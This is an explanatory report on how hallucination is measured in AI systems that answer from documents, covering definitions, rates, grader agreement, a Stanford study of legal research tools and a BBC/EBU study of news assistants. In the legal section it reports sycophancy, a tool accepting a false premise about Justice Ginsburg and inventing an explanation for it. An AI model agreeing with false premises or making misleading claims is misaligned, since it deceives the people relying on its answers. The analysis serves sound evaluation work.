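# Measuring hallucination in AI systems that answer from documents and data: metrics, human grading and where they disagree

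## What a hallucination rate measures when the answer has a source

A large language model is a program that produces text from patterns in its training text. Researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination. Since 2020, a common remedy has been to supply the model with material relevant to the question. A search program finds related passages in a collection of documents, or a query retrieves figures from a database, and the model writes its answer from the results. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation when the material comes from documents. A *grounded system* is any language model system that answers from material supplied with the question, and an answer's *source* is the material supplied for it.

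Grounding does not eliminate hallucination, so developers and buyers want to measure how much remains. The usual measure is the *hallucination rate*, the share of units (claims, sentences or whole answers) that a labeller marked as hallucinated under a stated definition. The labeller may be a person, called a *grader* here, or a model, called a *judge*. Because the unit, the labeller and the definition can all vary, two competent teams can test the same system and publish rates that differ tenfold.

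Errors enter at several points. The search can miss the right passage or return an outdated one. The source itself can be wrong. The model can misread a good source, or add something from its training that the source doesn't contain. Retrieval can also introduce errors. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be factual, describes cases in which a model had the right answer until a misleading passage led it to a wrong one. Better retrieval doesn't guarantee that answers will keep closer to the retrieved passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 set-ups and found a correlation of −0.01 between how well a set-up ranked the relevant passages and how closely its answers kept to them, though pooling so many different set-ups could hide patterns within families of them.

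### Faithful and correct

A *claim* is one checkable statement within an answer. An answer is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it, and *correct* if its claims are true. An answer can have one property without the other, because a source can contain errors or leave out true facts.

An invented company had revenue of €421 million in 2025, but its annual report gives €412 million because of a typing error. The report correctly gives €380 million for 2024. A user asks a grounded system how revenue changed, and the system has only this report as its source.

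| Answer | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose in 2025." | yes | yes |
| "Revenue in 2025 was €412 million." | yes | no |
| "Revenue in 2025 was €421 million." | no | yes |
| "Revenue in 2025 was €450 million." | no | no |

A grader who checks faithfulness flags the last two answers, while one who checks correctness flags the €412 million and €450 million answers. Both report a hallucination rate of 50%, but they flagged only one answer in common.

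All four combinations occur in practice. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, collected answers to queries from Tencent's search engine and had people label them sentence by sentence. One annotator compared each sentence with the supporting documents, then a second checked whether it was true, using web searches and reference works. Of 93,322 sentences, 13.14% were incorrect. In one example, the question is when Orwell wrote *1984*, the document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer is that he wrote it in 1949. Ma and colleagues attribute the error to over-reliance on a document that is accurate but misleading. A strict grader could equally call the answer unfaithful, since a publication date doesn't support a claim about when the book was written.

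Researchers disagree about which of the two should count as hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and to treat factual accuracy as a separate problem. They argue that judging truth requires an authority outside the system, which people may disagree about, whereas the source can be checked. By their definition, the €412 million answer is not a hallucination, but the true figure of €421 million is.

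Counting only claims the source doesn't support as hallucinations is sensible for an engineer who wants to know whether the model or the archive is at fault. It is less useful to the person who asked about revenue, because a perfectly faithful system running on a bad archive has a hallucination rate of zero and still passes on the archive's mistakes. Faithfulness is also much easier to check than factual accuracy, because the labeller needs only the answer and the source. That is a reason to check which of the two a low published rate measures.

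### Contradictions and unsupported additions

An answer can be unfaithful by contradicting the source, as the €421 million does, or by adding something that isn't in the source. If the report never mentioned Poland, for example, a statement that revenue rose "thanks to strong sales in Poland" would be an unsupported addition.

The distinction comes from research on automatic summarisation, where the source is the article to be summarised. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used 500 BBC news articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators marked every part of a summary that the article didn't support. The paper calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the article and *extrinsic* if it adds material from elsewhere. For example, one article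 named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London. One summary called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an extrinsic one.

In later work such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, and *HAD* (2025), a paper on detection, intrinsic means that the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic means that the output cannot be verified from the source. This is now the usual usage. It makes intrinsic narrower than it was originally, since the article about the mayoral race did not strictly deny that Khan was a former mayor. Bang and colleagues instead use extrinsic for output that is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic for output that either contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The example of sales in Poland is therefore extrinsic in the usual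 sense but intrinsic in theirs.

Additions are harder to judge because some of them are true. By the definition of Maynez and colleagues, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% of the best system's. The journalists had added things they knew, while the systems' additions were mostly wrong. Only about one in nine of the best system's hallucinated summaries was true. Those models were small by present standards, and the true share has probably risen as models have been trained on more text. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improved a summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls them "factual hallucinations" and also allows that they could improve a summary.

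Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set the stricter standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The system must point to some passages P, and a sentence s meets the standard if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Before applying the test, the grader fills in whatever the sentence leaves to context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system answers "he was 25 years old", the grader tests the sentence "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, because the standard allows simple arithmetic on the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the source is right, so the €412 million passes their test.

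In their trials, five graders judged each output. They first decided, without seeing the source, whether they could understand the output, and only then whether the source fully supported it. As a check, the team included models that were not given the source document. Graders found about 22% to 25% of those models' intelligible answers fully supported, against 87% to 88% for the same kind of model with the document, so the test does respond to whether the source supports an answer.

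### Sentences, claims and whole answers

Suppose a system writes ten answers of ten sentences each, and three of the hundred sentences are false, each in a different answer. The hallucination rate is 3% if we count sentences and 30% if we count answers that contain a false sentence. Both rates are valid, but a reader who mistakes the first for the second will think that only 3% of answers contain an error.

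If every sentence has the same probability *s* of containing a hallucination, and if hallucinations strike sentences independently of one another, then an answer of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With *s* = 1.5% and *n* = 20, that is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model that misreads a passage in its second sentence may well build on the misreading in the third and fourth, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. With the same 1.5% of sentences, the share of affected answers could be anything from 1.5%, if the errors fill whole answers, to 30%, if no two fall in the same one, so the formula's 26% is near the top of the range.

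The choice of unit can also change which system looks better. In the summarisation study, an older system that copied words from the article had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than the best system (63.3% compared with 64.1%). But the older system's hallucinated stretches were longer, and annotators marked 12,075 words in its summaries, compared with 9,302 in the best system's.

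Two of OpenAI's chatbots also rank differently depending on the measure. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 has a marginally lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The two measures differ both in the unit counted and in whether they include minor errors. If errors were independent, o3's roughly nine claims per response would lead to at least one error, major or minor, in about 70% of its responses. The reported 22.0% is lower because errors cluster in the same responses and because it counts only major errors, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

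OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document that accompanied the company's August models, describes a cleaner comparison between the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, on the same prompts. A language model with web access grades the claims, so both rates measure factual errors, whether or not the chatbot's own sources supported the claims. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and warns that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

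Grading by claim has its own complication, because the answer must first be split into claims. Bang and colleagues use a language model for this. Their example is a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag, which has a similar chrysanthemum to another flag, only smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. The resulting claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape but not the size, so the grader would never see a mistake about the size.

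### What a refusal does to the rate

A system can also decline to answer, for instance because the documents contain nothing on the question. *Coverage* is the share of questions that it answers at all. Refusals matter because researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different things:

- In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) the denominator is all questions.
- Bang and colleagues, in their test with short questions, divide by the questions the model attempted.
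- In *AA-Omniscience* (2025) it is every question the model failed to get right, refusals and partial answers included. The hallucination rate in *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of health assistants that remember earlier conversations, works much the same way.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how declining to answer can lower the error rate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. Neither model had a source in this test, but the arithmetic is the same for a system that does.

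| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model does better in every row, by a factor of three in two of them and by much less in the middle one. In Bang and colleagues' short-question test, the order depends on the measure. Claude 3 Haiku refused 63.64% of the questions and got 51.30% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4.13% and got 45.15% of the rest wrong. GPT-4o therefore hallucinates less when only answered questions are counted. Multiplying each error rate by coverage, the share of questions answered, gives the share of all questions that received a wrong answer, which is 19% for Haiku and 43% for GPT-4o. A system that refuses every question would score zero on this second measure, so it means little without the coverage.

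Current models differ in this respect as much as older ones did. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. Even when the right answer was among the options, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%.

Other filters change the denominator, as refusals do. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, graders could understand 43% of one small model's answers and rated 82.6% of those as attributable, so 36% of all its answers passed. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of a question-answering system for company data, scores correctness and faithfulness separately and warns that the faithfulness values are not comparable across all its configurations, because they were based on different numbers and types of responses.

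Most refusals are safe, but some include false information. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, found it in 17.2% of the 64 refusals reviewed by hand, typically in remarks about related topics that the model had offered instead.

### How far labellers agree

Two graders label the same 100 answers and give the same label to 94 of them. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. *Kappa*, in the version by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts the luck:

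$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each grader had assigned the same number of flags at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose each grader flags 5 of 100 answers as hallucinated, and 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 answers: those 2 and the 92 that neither flagged. By chance they would both flag an answer with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so *pₑ* = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each grader instead flags 50 answers and they share 47, they again agree on 94, but *pₑ* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.88.

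The difference between the two cases is the *prevalence*, meaning how common hallucinations are in the set. Some statisticians regard kappa's sensitivity to prevalence as a defect, but for hallucination research the low value is informative. In the first case, the graders flagged 8 answers between them and both flagged only 2 of those, so nearly all of their 94% agreement comes from answers that neither flagged. In the second case, they flagged 53 answers between them and both flagged 47.

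Rashkin and colleagues' trials show the same effect. In one set of conversations, graders found nearly every answer understandable. Pairs of graders agreed on that question 93% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60. Labels for whether the source supported the answer were more evenly split. Pairs agreed on those 88% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was higher, at 0.79.

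Three relatives of Cohen's kappa are common in this literature:

- Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders. Maynez and colleagues report values of 0.67 to 0.73 for three annotators labelling single words.
- Krippendorff's alpha, which Rashkin and colleagues use, also copes with missing labels and with graded scales.
- Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that makes it small when one label dominates. The first pair of graders above would score 0.93 on it instead of 0.37.

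With a spread like that, a reader needs to know which statistic a study used before reading anything into its value.

Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues also compared their trained graders with experts on news summaries. The graders agreed with the experts reasonably well on whether the source supported a summary (alpha 0.61), but no better than chance on whether the summary was understandable (alpha −0.04).

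The experts were two of the study's authors, who labelled 50 summaries separately and then resolved their disagreements. They tended to judge vague summaries more harshly than the graders did.

When reference labels are available, two error rates describe a labeller better than any agreement score. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound answers labelled as hallucinated, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of hallucinated answers labelled as sound.

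When hallucinations are rare, even a small false-positive rate distorts the measured hallucination rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a judge with a false-positive rate of 4% and a false-negative rate of 20% correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 sound answers. The measured hallucination rate is then 7.8% instead of 5%, and 49% of the flagged answers are sound. Some authors call that 49% the false-positive rate, so the same judge can have a false-positive rate of 4% in one paper and 49% in another.

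## Legal research tools graded by legal experts

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both launched AI systems that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*.

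The team, from Stanford and Yale, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking the questions the tools got wrong. The questions were of four kinds:

- 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. One asks for the four fair use factors in copyright law.
- 70 depended on the court or the date, such as whether a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.
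- 22 had a false premise. One asks for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Between 22 March and 22 April 2024, the team entered the questions into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides by the company's own lawyers rather than cases and statutes. In late May, the team added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes. For comparison, the team also put the questions to GPT-4 without giving it any sources, and told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless necessary.

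### What counted as a hallucination

Graders first labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement, even an immaterial one, made an answer incorrect, but a true but incomplete answer still counted as correct. Only correct answers received a second label. They were *grounded* if their key propositions cited law that supported them, *misgrounded* if the cited source didn't support the proposition or didn't apply, and *ungrounded* if a key proposition had no citation.

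By the study's definition, an answer is hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the labels with invented answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | First label | Second label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | correct | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | correct | misgrounded | hallucinated |
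| Yes, with no citation | correct | ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | none | hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | refusal | none | incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues also require it to rest on the law that governs the question. A correct answer about Ohio law that cited a Texas ruling would be misgrounded, even if it described the ruling accurately.

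This makes the definition unusually wide. It covers three of the four answers about the company with the typing error in its annual report: the two that are false, and the one that gives the true figure of €421 million, if it cites the report for that figure.

A trial query from before the main test shows why lawyers might want such demanding grading. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard and cited a real case that no court had overturned. But that case describes an older precedent, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A grader who compared the answer only with the cited case might well have passed it. A position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), similarly argues for judging an answer by whether the authority supports the claim for the jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings in question.

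The vendors' claims were narrower. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, made the "nearly zero" remark in a podcast interview. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) gives the context, which shows that Dahn was talking about made-up cases and statutes. A Thomson Reuters press release from December 2023 instead defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false". LexisNexis's promise covered only linked citations. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that a link lets the user open the reference, and that a missing link is a sign that the company could not validate the citation.

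Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep LexisNexis's promise by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. In one test, they asked about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI named a real case and gave its real citation, but another judge had decided it.

### Rates for all questions and for direct answers

The percentages below come from the counts in the study's appendix. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

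| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no source | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions, or 17%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 128 questions, or 63% (the article's text gives 62%). It hallucinated in 34 of its 74 direct answers, or 46%, more than twice the rate for Lexis+ AI.

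Every legal tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 over all questions, but among direct answers only Lexis+ AI was clearly better. Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the other two. The instruction not to hedge probably contributed to GPT-4's high rate over all questions, since it discouraged the model from declining to answer. The last column only approximates a rate per question attempted, because the incomplete answers include some that were correct but had no citation.

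With 202 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate, and about 27% to 39% for Westlaw's 33%, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The team reworded a few questions after registering them, and excluding those lowers the four tools' rates by one to four percentage points.

Answer length may explain part of the gap. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers have more chances to fail, because a single false statement is enough to make an answer fail.

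The formula for independent errors gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose Lexis+ AI had written 350 words instead of 219, with errors just as frequent per word. Its rate among direct answers would have risen from 21% to

$$1-(1-0.21)^{350/219}\approx 31\%$$

Westlaw's rate was 44%, so answer length would explain less than half of the difference, and even less if errors cluster in particular answers. Length can't explain why Practical Law's tool had the highest rate of the three, because its answers were the shortest.

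The kind of question mattered too, although the groups are small. On 20 questions asking for a well-established rule, Westlaw's tool hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never. On 30 questions about simple facts, GPT-4 hallucinated 17 times, Westlaw's tool five times and Lexis+ AI once. Westlaw's tool gave incomplete answers to 23 of those 30. A test that drew mostly on one of these groups could have ranked the systems differently.

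Some of the grading rules also affect the rates. Ten questions asked for a citation in the standard legal format, and graders marked the citation incorrect if the year or the court was missing. A formatting error could therefore count as a hallucination, and four of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations came from these questions. On questions with a false premise, a tool got credit just for reporting that it could find nothing relevant.

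### Why the answers failed

The tools list the documents they retrieve. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the hallucinated answers and sorted the likely causes into four types:

- *Naive retrieval* means that the search missed the best sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term.
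- *Inapplicable authority* means that the tool used a document from the wrong court or under the wrong statute, or one that is no longer good law. For a question about deadlines in bankruptcy, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court.
- A *reasoning error* is a misreading of a source, often a relevant one. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game Second Life. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.
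- *Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's mistaken premise. In another trial query, Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, when in fact she joined the majority. It explained the dissent by her views on international copyright, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's own summary.

An answer could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

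| Cause, as a share of the tool's hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Errors in Westlaw's tool mostly came from misinterpreting useful material, whereas those in Lexis+ AI more often came from retrieving the wrong material. Checking each answer against its retrieved documents would catch many misinterpretations but miss many retrieval errors, because an answer can accurately reflect a case that doesn't apply. These explanations are educated guesses, since the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

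The team also noticed Westlaw's tool stating rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software adds citations in a second pass and leaves out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, lawyers get no link for checking the claims most likely to be false.

### How far the graders agreed

Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand. They argued that a language model could not do this, partly because models at the time had trouble distinguishing a court's holding from its passing remarks, and partly because the reason an answer was wrong often lay outside the cited document, for example in a later case. The second problem would remain for a much better model if it were given only the answer and its sources.

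One of three graders labelled each answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth then relabelled a random sample of 48 answers, spread across tools and question types, without seeing the first labels or discussing them. This grader relied only on the written instructions, so the exercise tested the instructions as well as the graders. The two sets of labels matched for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.77.

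Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.854-0.77}{1-0.77}\approx 0.37$$

Chance agreement would be 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. Across all four tools, 44% of answers were accurate, 29% incomplete and 27% hallucinated, which would give about 0.35. No label is common or rare enough to distort the kappa, so it fairly describes agreement in this sample.

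The sample is small, though. If 41 of 48 labels match, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate is roughly 73% to 93%. At the lower end, the graders would disagree on more than one answer in four.

The 85.4% may also overstate agreement on the most important question, whether an answer was accurate or hallucinated, because stock refusals are easy to recognise. If 14 of the 48 answers were incomplete, in line with the overall share, and the graders agreed on all of them, the seven disagreements would fall among the other 34 answers. Agreement on those would be 79%, and kappa would be only about 0.56. The article doesn't report how the disagreements were distributed, so this is only one possibility.

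Disagreement does not necessarily bias a rate, because some errors cancel out. When the team added Westlaw's tool, they checked every hallucination label again, and the results barely changed, with Practical Law's accuracy going from 19% to 20%. They also acknowledge that groundedness may be a matter of degree. They counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although such a case can still be a useful place to start research.

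### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. In the company's *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. Thomson Reuters had designed it to decline questions that its guides don't cover, so on this view many of its incomplete answers meant it was working properly. LawSites agreed that the comparison with Lexis+ AI was unfair. It also noted that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark was about the untested Westlaw tool.

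Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool. Colbert wrote that the company provided access after seeing the paper shortly before publication, but according to the journal article, it did so after the initial release. The team then ran the same questions through Westlaw's tool within days.

Thomson Reuters was right that the product mattered, since Westlaw's tool answered twice as many questions accurately as Practical Law's. But it also hallucinated on almost twice as many, and among direct answers the two tools had about the same hallucination rate. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) concluded that Westlaw's tool "did not fare well".

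In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn then wrote that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found higher error rates because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

As described, that grading procedure is stronger than the study's single grader per answer. But Dahn's reply includes neither the test questions nor the criteria for accuracy, so outsiders can't check the 90%. He also doesn't say which types of question he considers unusual. The obvious candidates are questions with false premises and questions about simple facts. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on only 10 of the 52 questions of these types, compared with 56 of the other 150, so dropping them would raise its hallucination rate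 from 33% to 37%.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were not a sample of what lawyers ask, and they note that only the vendors know what customers ask. They chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. That is a good reason to use hard questions in a test of the marketing, but it also means that the 33% is not the chance that a lawyer's next answer from Westlaw would contain an error, even in 2024.

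LexisNexis also disputed the rate. Pfeifer told LawSites that the company's own analysis found far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as one, and that an upgrade in late April had already addressed many of the faults. The company still advertised its lead over Practical Law's tool in a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024).

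Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, made a more interesting objection. He prefers the word "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, and customers may worry just as much about a real case that doesn't fit the question. That is close to the study's own view. But he thinks a single error rate is too crude, because it treats these three as equal:

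- a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer
- a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer
- an answer that is entirely wrong

He considers the first two fairly harmless, because a lawyer who reads the cited law will notice them, and he says the third is rare.

Magesh and colleagues think that a real but misleading citation can be more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. Their disagreement with Dahn depends on what lawyers do with the citations. If lawyers read every source, Dahn is probably right about most wrong references, but the tool then saves them less time. Dahn himself says that even at an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer. Reporting his three types separately would have helped both sides, but the study's published rates can't be broken down that way.

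### Evaluations of newer tools

The products in the study are now out of date. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel in August 2025. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still quotes the range of 17% to 33% for commercial tools.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran the largest later comparison, *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it put 200 questions written by large law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. It later discarded one faulty question. ChatGPT could search the web, so all four were grounded systems. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from, and a third checked any score of zero.

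The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools outscored ChatGPT on citation quality by an average of six points. The lawyers' overall score, which combines accuracy, citations and presentation, was 69%, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi.

The 80% accuracy score is an average of marks from 0 to 3, so the remaining 20% is not the share of answers containing hallucinations. An answer gets 2 if it reaches the right conclusion with a minor factual error, but also if it leaves out part of the reference answer. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* comes close to treating the 20% as a hallucination rate when it says that about one response in five contains errors.

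A score of 80% is an average of 2.4 marks out of 3. A tool would get that score if graders gave 20% of its answers 0 and the rest 3, or 60% of its answers 2 and the rest 3. The share of answers marked below the maximum could therefore be anything from 20% to 60%, and some of those marks would reflect omissions, not false statements. The score can't be converted into a hallucination rate or compared with the 2024 figures.

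Vals AI's results do not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Letting vendors withdraw will tend to skew the published scores upward, since those with poor scores have good reason to do so. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

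Another approach is to measure hallucinations in the work people produce with a tool. In a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX describes, 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. Those using o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, did better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Errors in finished work are closer to what a client would care about, but they depend on how carefully the students checked, so they don't give a hallucination rate for the tool itself.

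Thomson Reuters has since published its own figures. In July 2026, Hron and Schwarz (2026) announced that the company's new language model, Thomson, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 on a range of legal and general benchmarks. These benchmarks compare models, while the 2024 study tested finished products, including their search and citations.

Court records provide examples of AI hallucinations but can't show how often they occur, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI without incident. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) says that most of the reported fabrications came from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms.

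Legal tools appear in some of these cases. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs in April 2026 after finding errors in one prepared with CoCounsel. The cited authorities were real, but some of the quotations were false. A definition of hallucination limited to invented cases would exclude these errors, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have counted any answer with such a quotation as a hallucination.

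## News assistants graded by journalists

In May and June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one "significant" issue.

The assistants were the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. Twenty-two broadcasters, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to all four. The organisers based the questions on real searches by the broadcasters' audiences and kept those that the most broadcasters had covered. They ranged from simple questions ("Who is the Pope?") to more complex ones ("How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"). 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to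 these questions, plus 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters added. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so refusals hardly affect the results.

Every prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled the broadcasters' own reporting. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from collecting their pages but lifted the blocks for the test.

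Journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate rating for direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources provided support the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning value judgements that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would learn enough to understand the answer

For each, the journalists could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. By the counts in the study's appendix, 17% of answers had significant issues with general accuracy and another 31% had minor ones. Under the legal study's rule that any false statement made an answer incorrect, about 48% would have counted as incorrect.

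### What the 45% includes

The accuracy and context columns below come from the appendix counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | General accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The BBC and EBU publish an accuracy figure of 20% because they also count misquotations. Of the 45% of answers that were flagged, more than half (25 percentage points) had no significant factual error or misquotation.

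Many of these had sourcing problems, a category that includes answers with no link to a specific page, so an answer can count towards the 45% even if everything in it is true. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked it whether Türkiye is in the EU, it answered and added that such a well-known fact didn't need a link.

Context problems are mostly omissions. Copilot had the most, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers. Omissions can mislead as badly as false statements. For example, ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

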